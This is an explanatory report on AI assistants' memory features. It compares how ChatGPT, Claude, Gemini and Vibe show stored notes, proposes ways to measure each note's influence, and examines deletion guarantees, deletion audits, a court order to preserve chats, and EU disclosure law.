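The new Gemini memory page sorts personal details into categories such as relationships, work and interests, and keeps a history of changes. Google officially offers it only to US adults with a paid plan, but *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026) describes opening it in a browser with a free account in another country. *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you* (Ellis, 2026) notes that the details come from connected apps as well as chats. Ellis had told Gemini in Afrikaans about having two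 cats, and the page showed this in English.

Mistral AI's assistant Vibe, formerly called Le Chat, lists its memories from newest to oldest and lets users edit each one. When Vibe recalls something during a chat, it is meant to show what it recalled, where that came from and why it is relevant. These are Mistral's own descriptions, not test results.

| Assistant | Form of the page | Does it show everything in memory? | Where users can find a source |
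|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Prose summary | No, according to OpenAI | Sources label below some replies |
| ChatGPT, older version | List of entries | All saved memories, but not what ChatGPT draws from past chats | Sources label below some replies |
| Claude | List of topics | Yes, according to Anthropic, but old chats are separate | Citations when Claude refers to old chats |
| Gemini | Details in categories | Unclear, because Gemini generates the page as a summary | Label for saved facts below some replies |
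| Vibe | List of memories | Yes, according to Mistral | Links when Vibe recalls something |

### What ChatGPT's summary gained and lost

ChatGPT's recall improved when the background profile replaced the list of saved memories. Failures on OpenAI's recall test fell by nearly half between 2025 and 2026, and the score for following preferences rose from 55.3 to 71.3 percent, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*.

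Users now see a summary of the profile instead of the profile itself. OpenAI says a detail may be missing because it is less relevant, is unsuitable for the summary, or comes from a source that ChatGPT doesn't display individually.

"Unsuitable" is the most troubling of these reasons because OpenAI doesn't define it. It could cover remarks about a user's character, like the ones that led Microsoft to hide its Bing profiles. Users would probably want to correct those remarks more than anything else on the page.

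The older list was also incomplete, because it never showed what ChatGPT drew from past chats. The summary gives users at least an outline of that material.

OpenAI could show users the whole text of the profile without losing the better recall, which comes from the process that writes the profile and doesn't depend on leaving things out of the page. In 2025, Simon Willison got ChatGPT to print the notes it had loaded about him.

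People are more likely to read a short page, and a complete one would reveal more to a partner or parent who picks up an unlocked phone. But a short page could still link to the full text and require a password to open it.

In August 2026, Anthropic replaced a summary that Claude had updated every 24 hours with a list of topics. It let users export their old memories until September 9 in case the new system had lost something. Anthropic published no recall scores with its announcement, so it is hard to say whether the list makes Claude less accurate.

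Some ChatGPT users strongly prefer the list of saved memories to a summary. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, Deltarune objected that a summary can't reliably preserve precise details, exceptions and priorities. Another user there had used saved memories as settings, for example to make ChatGPT patch drafts instead of rewriting them, but could no longer tell what information the model had, what it was inferring or why it answered as it did.

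A third user called saved memories "the database" and the summary "the dashboard", and worried that the summary might reduce notes on medication and follow-up dates to a line about having insomnia and taking sleep medication. In *Memory Summary cannot replace Saved Memories for creative work*, a fiction writer raised a similar concern about characters, plot threads and hidden foreshadowing.

People who post such complaints probably rely on memory more than most, so the posts don't show how many users lost something they needed. Some of the details may not be lost, because a detail missing from the summary can still be in the profile, but users have no good way to find out. In *How Does ChatGPT Decide Which Memories to Retrieve?*, chiemi_baba reported that ChatGPT could sometimes retrieve memories from February 2026 but not ones from July 2025. The user couldn't tell whether this was a fault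 or intended.

A forum representative who signed as Mark G. replied to Deltarune that OpenAI didn't intend the summary to replace saved memories. But OpenAI calls the older system "legacy" on its help page, and some users took this as a sign that it would eventually disappear.

For now, users who have the option can select "Saved memories" in the memory settings to go back to the older list, and "Try improved memory" to return to the new system. Depending on the plan, the older list can include search, sorting and version history. The requests in *Memory Summary Cannot Replace Saved Memories for Power Users and Business Workspaces* include version history, export tools and memories that users can pin so that the system always keeps them.

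Someone who goes back because they want to see everything would also need to turn off "Reference chat history", if their settings include it, because ChatGPT can otherwise still use past chats that aren't on the list. They would then lose most of the improvement in recall that OpenAI has reported since 2024.

### Four things a page could show

An inspection page could show each memory's content, its source, whether the user stated it or the system inferred it, and how it affects replies.

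The page should show the exact words that the model receives, because a paraphrase can hide the problem the user needs to fix. If a note says in the present tense that the user has a cough, but the page shows "has had respiratory symptoms", the user won't see that the model may treat the cough as current. A translation such as Ellis's is convenient, but the page should also let users open the original.

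Users should be able to see which chat, file or email a memory came from, and its date. Assistants have stored text written by outside parties, so a memory may reflect something the user never said. Users can also check the source to find ordinary mistakes. For example, someone who doesn't recognize "is training for a triathlon" could open the chat and find that their brother had borrowed the phone.

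ChatGPT's first memory page couldn't show which chat a memory came from, because memories weren't linked to specific conversations, as OpenAI explained in 2024. The newer Sources label can link to a past chat, but only from a reply that used that chat. A memory page could provide the same link for items that haven't affected any reply yet.

Companies differ in how they describe the third feature, whether an item was stated or inferred. Microsoft says the memories of its assistant, Copilot, are what Copilot "infers from your chats". Mistral AI promises that Vibe stores only what users have put in their prompts and infers nothing. That promise is hard to keep strictly, because a note that someone is vegetarian is an inference if they only asked for vegetarian recipes.

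A label such as "inferred from a request for recipes" would show users which items to check first. Based on the ratings in Dash and colleagues' study, an average list of saved memories would have four or five such labels. The assistant could also ask the user to confirm an inference before relying on it for anything important. Since a model would probably assign these labels and could get some wrong, the page should show the source beside each one.

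The effect on replies is the hardest of the four to show. A company can easily log how often an item enters the context window, but an item may be there without affecting the reply. Existing labels can also be wrong. ChatGPT's Sources label can leave things out, and Google warns that Gemini may show its "Your saved info" label by mistake. To find out whether an item changed a reply, someone has to remove the item and check whether the reply changes.

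### Influence and coverage

An item's influence is the change in how often a feature appears in the reply when a tester removes that item. The tester runs the request many times with all the items in place and many times without that one, then subtracts one rate from the other. Each version needs many runs because language models can answer the same request differently each time.

Suppose an assistant has stored 40 items about a user, one of which is "recovering from knee surgery". The user asks for a weekend itinerary in Edinburgh, and a tester counts the replies that advise against steep walks. With the item, 14 of 20 replies (70 percent) do so, compared with 1 of 20 (5 percent) without it, because the model occasionally gives this advice to anyone. The item's influence is therefore 65 percentage points. These numbers are invented, but if they were real, the 95 percent confidence interval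 would run from about 36 to 81 points. Twenty runs per condition are enough to show that the item matters, but not to measure its influence precisely.

Detecting smaller effects takes many more runs. The tester would need about 200 replies with the item and 200 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 20 percent.

Coverage is the share of influential items that the page shows. To measure it for this account, the tester could try each of the 40 items on 50 everyday requests, and count an item as influential if it changes how often a chosen feature appears by at least 40 percentage points on any request. If each feature normally appears in about half of the replies, around 30 of these 2,000 comparisons would pass by chance, so the tester has to repeat every passing comparison with fresh replies.

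Coverage is the share of influential items that the page shows, not the share of all items. If eight of 40 items are influential and the page shows six of those eight, coverage is 75 percent. A page that shows 30 of the 40 items has zero coverage if the ten missing items include all eight influential ones. A page that shows only those eight has full coverage.

Coverage would be a good test of ChatGPT's memory summary. If OpenAI is right that the details the summary leaves out are mostly less relevant, it could be short and still have high coverage. OpenAI could publish the coverage figure next to its recall scores, so users would know what they had given up for better recall.

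The test is expensive. Generating twenty replies for each combination of item and request takes 40,000 replies, plus another 1,000 with all the items in place, not counting repeats. A company could afford to run it on a set of test accounts after each major update, but not for every user.

Explaining one puzzling reply takes less testing. Testing all 40 items on that request takes 800 replies, or 20 per item, plus 20 with everything in place. If a single item is responsible, the tester can find it faster by removing half of the items at once. If the feature disappears, the cause is in the removed half; otherwise, it is in the other half. Repeating this narrows 40 items to one in at most six rounds, or 120 replies.

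Both methods can fail when several items contain the same fact. Suppose the assistant also has a note that the user "prefers flat routes because of a bad knee". The invented results might then look like this.

| What the tester removes | Replies that advise against steep walks | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14 of 20 | |
| The note on surgery | 14 of 20 | 0 points |
| The note on flat routes | 13 of 20 | 5 points |
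| Both notes | 1 of 20 | 65 points |

When two saved notes carry the same fact, removing one at a time makes each seem to have no effect on the answer, because the other takes its place. A page that shows which memories affected an answer could then leave out both without lowering its measured coverage, even though together they determine the answer. Testers can avoid this by removing together all the items that carry the fact, including copies in old chats and connected apps. But they have to find them all first, and repeated facts are common in systems that keep transcripts, notes and a profile.

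Results also depend on which feature of the reply the tester measures. The note on surgery might not affect which restaurants the assistant suggests but still make the whole reply more cautious. A note's influence on the assistant's opinions is easy to miss, because a reply can side with the user without mentioning any note.

A background profile adds another difficulty because its sentences aren't independent. The tester can delete the sentence about surgery, but the same fact may have led the system to write elsewhere that the user has become less active.

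High influence is sometimes appropriate. A nut allergy should affect every recipe the assistant suggests, so a low score for that note would be alarming. Users can see from the measure which items affect an answer, but they still have to judge whether those items are true and belong there.

### Tools that researchers have built

In *Ghost of the past*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024) presented an early tool for inspecting memory in the chat window. They first interviewed 40 people in China, with an average age of 22.6, about chatbot memory. Thirty hadn't noticed any notification when a chatbot added something to memory. None had noticed private details on the page for managing memories, which listed the entries without highlighting anything sensitive.

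The researchers then built MemoAnalyzer, a browser plug-in that opens a pop-up after each exchange. The pop-up lists private information that a language model can infer from what the user has typed so far. Each item's colour shows how sensitive it is, from blue to red, and its opacity shows the model's confidence in it. Clicking an item shows the earlier messages and memories behind it, with the relevant words highlighted, and the user can change or delete them.

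This covers three of the four things a page could show: the content, its source, and the fact that the items are inferences. It doesn't show how the items affect replies.

In a five-day lab study, researchers compared MemoAnalyzer with ChatGPT's own memory controls and with a version in which people made changes by hand. The 36 participants did tasks from work, study and everyday life. With MemoAnalyzer, participants were more aware of privacy risks and protected their information better, while working about as fast. They also rated it higher for control, transparency and trust.

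The study shows that people will use such a tool when it is shown to them, but five days in a lab can't show whether they would still read the pop-up after a month at home. MemoAnalyzer also estimates what someone could infer from a user's messages. The assistant may have stored something else, so a reassuring pop-up doesn't prove that the assistant's memory is harmless.

Dash and colleagues designed a tool called Attribution Shield that works before a message reaches the assistant. It predicts what ChatGPT would save from the message, warns the user if the result would be sensitive, and suggests a different wording. For example, instead of asking "How do I tell my boss about my epilepsy?", a user could ask how an employee might raise epilepsy with a manager. The answer would be similar, but ChatGPT would have less reason to record that the user has epilepsy.

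The researchers made the predictions by training open models on memories from donated ChatGPT histories. The models' versions were about 60 percent similar in meaning to the real entries. More than 94 percent of the reworded questions no longer linked the sensitive information to the user.

These results come from donated data, and no users tried the tool in this evaluation. The researchers checked that each new question had a similar meaning to the original, which doesn't guarantee an equally useful answer. Someone who leaves their kidney disease out of a question about painkillers may get advice that is dangerous for them. Attribution Shield is therefore better suited to facts that don't affect the answer.

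*Semantic Commit* (2025), by Vaithilingam and colleagues, examines what happens when a user edits an item. It presents a tool that checks new information against an existing list, flags conflicting entries and suggests revisions. Twelve people tried it, partly on lists in the style of ChatGPT's memories. Half chose to flag the conflicts first and then resolve each one separately, although the tool could also revise the whole list at once.

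This preference matters for products where users type a request and the assistant edits its own memory. When Ellis told Gemini to remove the fact about the two cats, a pop-up confirmed the change afterwards. That is probably enough for a simple fact, but when something like a divorce or a new job affects several items, the assistant could show the old and new wording and let the user approve each change.

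### If few people open the page

A reasonable objection is that most users will never inspect any of this. Zhang and colleagues cite several studies of how many people open privacy policies. On Yahoo's website in 2002, 0.3 percent of users read the policy, and a public controversy about privacy raised this to only 1 percent. In an experiment with an invented search engine, none of the 120 participants opened the privacy policy. The highest figure they cite is 26 percent, among people joining a simulated social network.

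People will probably be more likely to read a memory page than a privacy policy, which is long, legalistic and the same for everyone. The page is about them, and people are curious about what others think of them. But the interviews about the plain list of memories suggest that even those who open the page may overlook what matters.

Letting users inspect memory in the chat helps with the first problem. Users of MemoAnalyzer didn't have to visit the settings, and neither do people who see a citation in Claude or a link in Vibe. They also see an item when it is relevant, so they have a reason to care whether it is right.

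In-chat designs also have limits. Thirty of the 40 interviewees overlooked messages in the chat, and many people would probably start to ignore a pop-up that opened after every exchange. A citation covers only what the assistant used in that reply, and the assistant may not cite everything it used. Users can easily ask the assistant what it remembers, but Ellis found that Gemini's answers were inconsistent and sometimes incomplete.

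The page and the chat work best together. A puzzling reply gives people a reason to check what the assistant remembers, and a link in the reply could take them to the item on the page, with its source and a button to correct it. The page would also show related items, so someone who finds one note about an old job could correct the others at the same time.

The page can also help users who read only a few items by listing the most influential ones first. In the example with 40 items, eight of them influential, someone who reads five items in random order will see one influential item on average. If the page sorts by influence, all five will be influential. Companies can't run thousands of replies for every user to measure influence, but they could sort by a simpler estimate, such as how often an item enters the context window, and check on test accounts how well that estimate predicts influence.

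## What can deletion and reset guarantee?

Someone who finds a private or mistaken note about themselves may want it to stop affecting replies, or may want the company to stop storing it. Either can happen without the other. A deleted chat can stay in a company's logs for weeks without affecting any reply, and a saved memory can keep affecting replies after the user deletes the chat it came from. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of memory systems, similarly distinguishes forgetting, which makes a memory less likely to surface, from deletion, which changes what the system stores.

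### What each action removes in ChatGPT

The table is based on OpenAI's help pages as they stood in late October 2026.

| Action | What it removes or stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't mention this again" | Some future references to the information | The chat, file or email it came from |
| Delete a chat | The chat, at once from the account and within 30 days from OpenAI's systems, with exceptions | Any saved memory made from it |
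| Delete a saved memory | Its use in later replies | Mentions in old chats, and a log for up to 30 days |
| Turn off "Reference chat history" | Use of past chats, and within 30 days the information drawn from them | The chats and all saved memories |
| Turn memory off | Personalization from memory | Past chats, and limited safety uses |
| "Delete and turn off memory" | The information shown in the memory summary, and personalization | Past chats, and limited safety uses |
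| Use a temporary chat | Nothing already stored, but the chat adds nothing to memory | Possibly a copy for up to 30 days |
| Delete all chats | Every conversation, including those in projects | Saved memories, files and connected apps |
| Disconnect an app | Future access to the app | Past chats that already used its content |

Turning memory off is the action users could most easily mistake for deletion. The old chats remain, and if the user turns memory on again, ChatGPT can build new notes from them. Someone who turns memory off after a divorce and back on a year later may find the divorce mentioned in the new notes.

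The same thing can happen on a smaller scale if a user deletes a saved memory but keeps the chat. OpenAI therefore advises deleting both, along with any copies in the memory summary, archived chats, the Library and connected apps. It is probably safer to delete the chat first, so the system can't use it to recreate the memory.

OpenAI describes "Delete and turn off memory" as deleting the information shown in the summary. The summary can omit parts of the profile, and users can't tell from this wording what happens to those parts.

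A temporary chat prevents many of these problems, but only while it stays temporary. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* explains that if the user saves the chat, it becomes a regular chat that ChatGPT can use for memory, even if the user began it without personalization.

No single button deletes everything an assistant has stored about a user. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of assistants with persistent memory, says that ChatGPT users have to delete memories, chats, files and app data separately. Deleting the whole account comes closest, but OpenAI allows itself 30 days to remove the chats, and longer if it has legal or security reasons to keep them.

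### Safety uses that continue when memory is off

OpenAI limits the safety uses in the table to "rare, high-risk situations", but they also apply to temporary chats. The memory settings don't control these safety uses because OpenAI treats them as separate from personalization.

There is a good reason for the exception. If someone describes a suicide plan in one chat and then asks about safe painkiller doses in another, the question looks harmless on its own. An assistant that can't see the first chat could give an answer that helps the person carry out the plan.

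But a user who turns memory off to put a bad period behind them may still get replies influenced by it, and nothing in the settings would show this. The same could happen to a novelist who once asked about poisons. OpenAI doesn't explain on its help page which situations count, how long it keeps the context, or whether deleting the original chats removes it. It could publish all three without revealing how to evade the safeguard, and it could mention the exception next to the memory switch.

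### How Claude and Gemini compare

Anthropic also removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my data?*. If the user has allowed training, Anthropic may keep de-identified chats for up to five years. If its automated systems flag a chat as violating the usage policy, the company keeps the text for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven.

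Deleting a chat apparently doesn't delete what Claude's new memory system saved from it. mythos.one, a personal website, reports that users have to remove those entries by hand, whereas the older system dropped the contents of deleted chats from its summary. Claude is more cautious than ChatGPT about sensitive topics. Anthropic says that when a user turns on memory for these topics, Claude doesn't go back through earlier chats to save them. It never stores government identity numbers, criminal history or immigration status.

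Google's main exception to deletion is for chats seen by human reviewers. In its March 2025 privacy notice for Gemini, Google (2025) said it kept these chats for up to three years, separately from the user's account, even if the user deleted their activity. It also saved chats for up to 72 hours when activity was switched off.

### Where one diagnosis can end up

Suppose a user tells ChatGPT that they have just been diagnosed with type 2 diabetes and asks it to plan a week of dinners. The diagnosis is now in the chat. ChatGPT may also save it as a memory, because OpenAI has only partly succeeded in training ChatGPT not to save health details unless asked.

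The background profile may also contain the diagnosis, or a consequence of it such as "prefers low-sugar meals". A user who searches the summary for the word "diabetes" would miss the meal preference. If the user uploaded their lab results, the Library may hold a copy. If they connected Gmail, ChatGPT may be able to read the clinic's appointment reminder. Disconnecting Gmail stops ChatGPT from reading the reminder again, but an old chat that quoted it still contains the quotation.

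Users can't open the copies that remain after deletion. OpenAI may keep a log of the deleted memory for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. It removes the deleted chat within 30 days, but OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* makes an exception for chats the company has already de-identified. If the user left "Improve the model for everyone" on, the diagnosis may also be in training data.

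Other messages can reveal the diagnosis without naming it. The user may have asked whether metformin, a common diabetes drug, causes nausea, or where to buy test strips. *MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such traces reveal. The researchers wrote conversations that averaged 2,893 messages and together contained 456 secrets. At least one message stated each secret, and eight others only hinted at it. The researchers deleted the messages that stated a secret, then gave a model a multiple-choice question about it.

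Deletion seemed to help when the model had to find the answer through the memory system's own search. In the simplest of the five systems, correct answers fell from 91–95 percent to 57–60 percent. But when the model received the surviving hints directly, it still identified 85 to 99 percent of the secrets, depending on the system and model. After a language model chose ten more messages to delete, 39 to 76 percent of the secrets were still recoverable, although deleting five well-chosen messages would have been enough to make any one of them unrecoverable.

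Zhang and colleagues planted the hints deliberately, so an ordinary secret may leave weaker ones. Their result still matters for anyone who checks a deletion by asking the assistant what it knows. An assistant that can't answer at first may find the hints later, when its search for a question about feet or eyesight turns up different messages.

### Why training data is a harder problem

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, by the lawyers Loomba and Leong (2026), points out that the stores that hold an assistant's notes are much like a conventional database. A company can search them for the diagnosis and delete what it finds. It can't do this with a model's weights, because no particular weight contains the diagnosis. During training, each piece of text slightly changes a great many weights, and other people's text also changes those same weights.

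The surest way to remove a text's influence on a model is to retrain it without that text, which would be far too expensive for one user's request. Britain's data protection regulator acknowledges in draft guidance that erasure "may not be possible without retraining the model" (quoted in Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026, *FORGETMENOT*). Researchers are working on cheaper methods, known as machine unlearning, but reliable removal is still an unsolved problem.

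Companies therefore promise less about training. If a user deletes a chat, Anthropic excludes it from future training but does not remove it from training runs already in progress or models already trained.

Saved memories and training data also carry different risks. A saved diagnosis can enter the context window of the user's next chat, while a single remark in a vast training set will usually have no noticeable effect on replies. But if a model did memorize the remark, it could appear in a stranger's conversation, and the original user could not prevent that by changing their settings.

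One way to avoid the problem is to keep facts out of the weights. *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (2026) examines a model designed to look facts up in an external database. The model almost never gave a deleted answer when the database was disconnected, but 13.6 percent of the answers survived in one version of the test when it was connected, because the database still held related entries under other names or wordings. Those entries can at least be found and removed.

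### The deleted chats that OpenAI had to keep

In 2025, a court prevented OpenAI from keeping its promise to remove deleted chats within 30 days. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's output logs as evidence. In January, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI preserve everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymize the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI objected that users had requested the deletions and that many privacy laws provide for such requests.

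On May 13, after OpenAI gave no assurance that it would keep such chats voluntarily, the judge ordered it to preserve all output logs "that would otherwise be deleted" (Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*). The order applied even when a user requested deletion or a privacy law required it. OpenAI appealed to the district judge, Sidney Stein, who upheld the order in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

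The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most developers who used OpenAI's models in their own software, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). It didn't cover Enterprise or Edu customers. Developers with a "zero data retention" agreement were also unaffected, because OpenAI never stored their text.

The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025), an agreement that the judge approved on October 9, ended OpenAI's duty to preserve newly deleted chats as of September 26, 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the chats it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to continue preserving chats from accounts linked to websites that the publishers listed.

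OpenAI says the remaining data dates from April to September 2025. The order came in May, but a chat deleted in mid-April could still have been waiting for removal then, which would explain the April start. The company says that only a small legal and security team can access the data, and that it can use the data only to meet legal obligations.

The court later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified conversations, eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs* reports, and another 88 million logs in March 2026. In July 2026, the publishers asked for sanctions and accused OpenAI of deleting relevant conversations, but there was no finding on that allegation at the time. The case was still awaiting a major ruling in November, Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, so OpenAI may well still hold the preserved chats.

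Most people whose chats OpenAI had to keep had nothing to do with the lawsuit. A company can promise to delete data on schedule unless the law prevents it, but it can't guarantee that a court won't order it to keep the data. Only data the company never stored is safe from such an order, so temporary chats are still exposed if the company keeps them for 30 days.

### What a full reset means

A chat in a legal archive needn't affect any reply, so a reset can succeed even if a copy exists somewhere. A full reset is complete if, for any request, the account's replies follow the same distribution as those of an account that never held the information:

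P(reply | request, account after reset) = P(reply | request, account that never held it)

The definition compares probabilities because replies vary from run to run. Two replies can't show whether a reset worked, whether or not they match.

Both accounts must use the same model and settings. If the company has trained that model on the diagnosis, both accounts could reveal it, and the comparison wouldn't show a difference. A reset therefore covers only memory, and claims about logs and training data need separate evidence.

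If the user wants to erase everything, the account for comparison is a new one. The right comparison is harder to define if the user wants to remove only a diabetes diagnosis. Someone who never had diabetes might never have asked for low-sugar dinners, so it is unclear whether those recipes should go too. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) proposes a strict definition of deletion that includes every later message derived from the deleted content, but a user who likes the recipes may prefer to keep them. The assistant could list what it would remove under each option and let the user choose.

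A selective deletion also has to leave unrelated memories intact. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,742 questions that tests whether a memory system removes what the user specified and preserves the rest. If the benchmark tested only removal, a system could get a perfect score by deleting every memory.

### How to test a reset

Testers can create accounts and plant facts in them. They might give each account an invented cat with a name chosen at random from thousands, so that a model has almost no chance of guessing it. For medical facts, they could assign one of 20 rare conditions at random and work out how often a guess would be right.

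The test needs three groups of accounts. The first receives the fact and then goes through a reset with the controls that ordinary users have. The second never receives the fact. The third receives it and keeps it, to check that the questions can detect it. If the assistant never mentions the cat in the third group, the cat's absence from the first group's answers doesn't show that the reset worked.

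Some questions should ask for the fact directly ("What is my cat called?"), and others should set a task that calls for it ("Write a label for my cat's carrier"). Testers should ask soon after the reset and again after 31 days, when the usual deletion period has passed. They should also turn memory off and on again to see whether old chats bring the fact back. They should ask each question on a separate account that hasn't been queried since the reset, because a reply that includes the cat's name puts it in a new chat, and the system could save it again from there.

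Suppose the testers ask 300 independent questions and find no leaks. If the true leak rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5 percent when p is just under 1 percent. The testers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 1 percent. To lower that limit to 0.1 percent, they would need about 3,000 questions without a leak.

Even a 1 percent leak rate matters over many requests. If each request carried an independent 1 percent risk, someone who made 100 requests for which the diagnosis is relevant would have a 63 percent chance of seeing it come up at least once. The result also applies only to questions like those in the test.

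The tests also need to be independent. If testers ask ten accounts 30 questions each, one surviving note could affect all 30 replies from an account, so it is safer to count this as ten tests than as 300. If none of the ten accounts leaks, testers can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the reset fails in fewer than about 26 percent of accounts.

A deleted fact can also influence replies without appearing in them. To detect this, testers can compare the first and second groups the same way they measure a single note's influence, for example by counting the replies that advise seeing a doctor. No number of replies can prove that two distributions are identical, but a company can report how large a difference its test could have missed.

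### What the first audits found

Jarin, Le and Markopoulou tested deletion in five commercial products in June and July 2026. They invented two people with 83 personal details each, such as a medical condition or a job promotion. In chats on some accounts, a program mentioned these details in passing, while on others it pasted in text containing phrases such as "remember this". The researchers then deleted all chats and memories, waited 48 hours and asked about each detail directly.

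| Product | Replies revealing a detail mentioned in passing | Replies revealing a detail from text with memory cues |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 26.7% | 28.3% |
| Copilot | 23.8% | 1.9% |
| Replika | 13.4% | 17.8% |
| Claude | 0.6% | 5.0% |
| Gemini | 0.0% | 7.9% |

ChatGPT is unlikely to have guessed some of the details it revealed, such as ulcerative colitis and estrangement from parents. Deleting the saved memories made little difference for ChatGPT, which had revealed 35 percent of the details mentioned in passing when Jarin and colleagues deleted only the chats. Claude's rate fell much further, from 10.1 to 0.6 percent.

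The background profile could explain ChatGPT's result. OpenAI promises to delete information drawn from past chats within 30 days after a user turns off "Reference chat history". The researchers describe deleting all chats and saved memories, but don't mention turning off that setting, and they waited only two days. The audit shows that ChatGPT can keep using information after a user has deleted everything they can see. It doesn't show that OpenAI fails to delete the information eventually. Many users would probably also delete only what they can see and expect an immediate effect.

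The figures are also less precise than they look. Copilot did far better with the details it had been told to remember, the opposite of what one would expect. The study used only two invented people, so one account with slow deletion could change a result considerably. It also had no comparison accounts that had never received the details.

In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) compared two copies of a small open model. They gave the first copy access to a memory that contained a secret code, let the memory system write a summary, and then deleted the original message. The second copy had a matching memory that had never contained the code. When asked directly, the first copy gave the exact code in about two thirds of cases, and the second never did.

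The summary in this experiment copied the messages word for word, and the deletion was designed to leave it intact. The high leak rate is therefore unsurprising and doesn't measure how often commercial products fail. In a harder version, the code was gone, but its three parts remained in separate records, along with the rule for combining them. Three models reconstructed between 62 and 99 percent of the codes.

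Saleh and colleagues also tested a system that recorded which messages had gone into each summary. When a user deleted a message, the system deleted or rebuilt every summary based on it. No leaks remained in these tests. A filter that only stopped the model from saving the code again was not enough, because the summary still contained the code. This remedy depends on a complete record of where each note came from, which users also need to check a note's source.

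Even a careful edit may fall short of the reset definition. In *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, Ramesh (2026) removed an exchange from a memory built into an open model and compared the result with rerunning the conversation without that exchange. The edited model revealed fewer deleted answers than one that had only been told to forget. But a statistical test could still distinguish its memory from one that had never stored the exchange, probably because the exchange had already affected what the model stored afterwards. The safest way to remove something from a background profile may therefore be to rebuild the profile from the remaining chats instead of cutting out a sentence.

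### When a reset does harm

A perfect reset can also hurt people. In February 2023, the companion app Replika removed erotic role play, and many users felt that their companion had become someone else. *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas and colleagues, 2024) found that users who perceived this change in identity mourned the loss and valued the "new" companion less. When another companion app, Soulmate, closed, some users were indifferent, others grieved as if a person had died, and some tried to recreate their companion on another service (Jaime Banks, *Deletion, departure, death*, 2024).

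Replika changed what its companions would do, and Soulmate's users lost the whole product, so neither event was a memory reset. In both cases, the company also made the decision, unlike when a user chooses to delete a note. The studies are therefore a strong argument against imposing resets on users and a weaker one against offering them. If a company automatically wiped memory without warning to interrupt a delusional spiral or an unhealthy attachment, it could distress a person who is already vulnerable.

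People who use an assistant only for practical tasks can lose useful information too, such as a novel's plot details or a note about an allergy. If they press "delete everything" in a bad mood or by mistake, they may not notice the consequences until much later.

Deletion should be easy, since people sometimes need to remove information quickly. Confirmation, export and undo can prevent most accidental losses. Before a reset, the assistant could show what it is about to delete, with allergies and other safety details at the top. It should also explain what will remain, such as old chats or files. One confirmation is enough, and it shouldn't include a plea from the companion to stay.

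An export lets people keep their history or take it to another service, as some of Soulmate's users tried to do. A company that has to change or close a product could offer an export, as Anthropic did when it replaced Claude's memory system. It could also give users enough notice to say goodbye.

An undo option conflicts with deletion because the company has to keep a copy of the data to restore. But OpenAI and Anthropic already allow themselves up to 30 days to remove deleted chats. They could let users restore their data during some of that time, provided the assistant can't use the deleted data. The copy would also need protection from anyone else with access to the account. Someone hiding a pregnancy from a violent partner can't risk the partner pressing "restore", so users should be able to skip the undo period and delete their data immediately.

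## What does the law already require?

Companies could change most of the notices, memory pages and delete buttons described so far in their next update, but they can't change a user's legal rights. In the European Union, most of these rights come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also binds companies elsewhere that offer services to people in the EU. In the United States, they depend largely on the state, and California's are among the strongest.

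Legislators wrote few of these rules with assistant memory in mind. They cover stored notes fairly well but hardly address how a note affects a particular reply.

### What companies have to tell users

Article 13 of the GDPR requires a company that collects data from someone to tell them what it will use the data for, how long it will keep it and what rights they have. Article 14 imposes similar duties for data from other sources, such as a friend's email in a connected inbox. A company can usually meet both duties with a privacy notice, so it doesn't have to announce each new memory in the chat. It is less clear how either article applies to a conclusion the company draws itself, since neither the user nor anyone else supplied it.

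Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI. The notice must appear where people will see it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that a statement buried in the terms and conditions isn't enough. But the notice only has to tell people that they are talking to an AI, so a label reading "You are interacting with an AI system" meets the duty even if the assistant has months of notes about the user.

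Memory could still affect how the duty applies. Companies can leave out the notice if it is obvious that the user is dealing with an AI, and the Commission lists "advanced personalised interaction" among the features that may affect whether it is obvious. A company whose assistant draws on a user's past could therefore find it harder to claim this exception. One notice is usually enough, but the Commission expects reminders where people may form emotional attachments, as with AI companions. The assistant must also disclose that it is an AI when someone asks about its nature, but Article 50 gives users no equivalent right to be told about the notes when they ask how it knew something.

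An amendment to the EU's AI Act that took effect on July 27, 2026 delayed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2, 2027, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Companies whose systems were on the market by August 2026 also had until December 2, 2026 to start marking AI-generated content in a machine-readable way. Neither delay affects the chatbot notice. Breaking Article 50 can cost a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

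EU consumer law may go further, because it prohibits misleading omissions about a product's main characteristics. The Commission writes in its guidelines that the AI in a subscription chatbot or companion app may be a characteristic that the seller has to disclose before the customer signs up. A lawyer could argue the same about memory that is on by default, although the guidelines don't discuss it.

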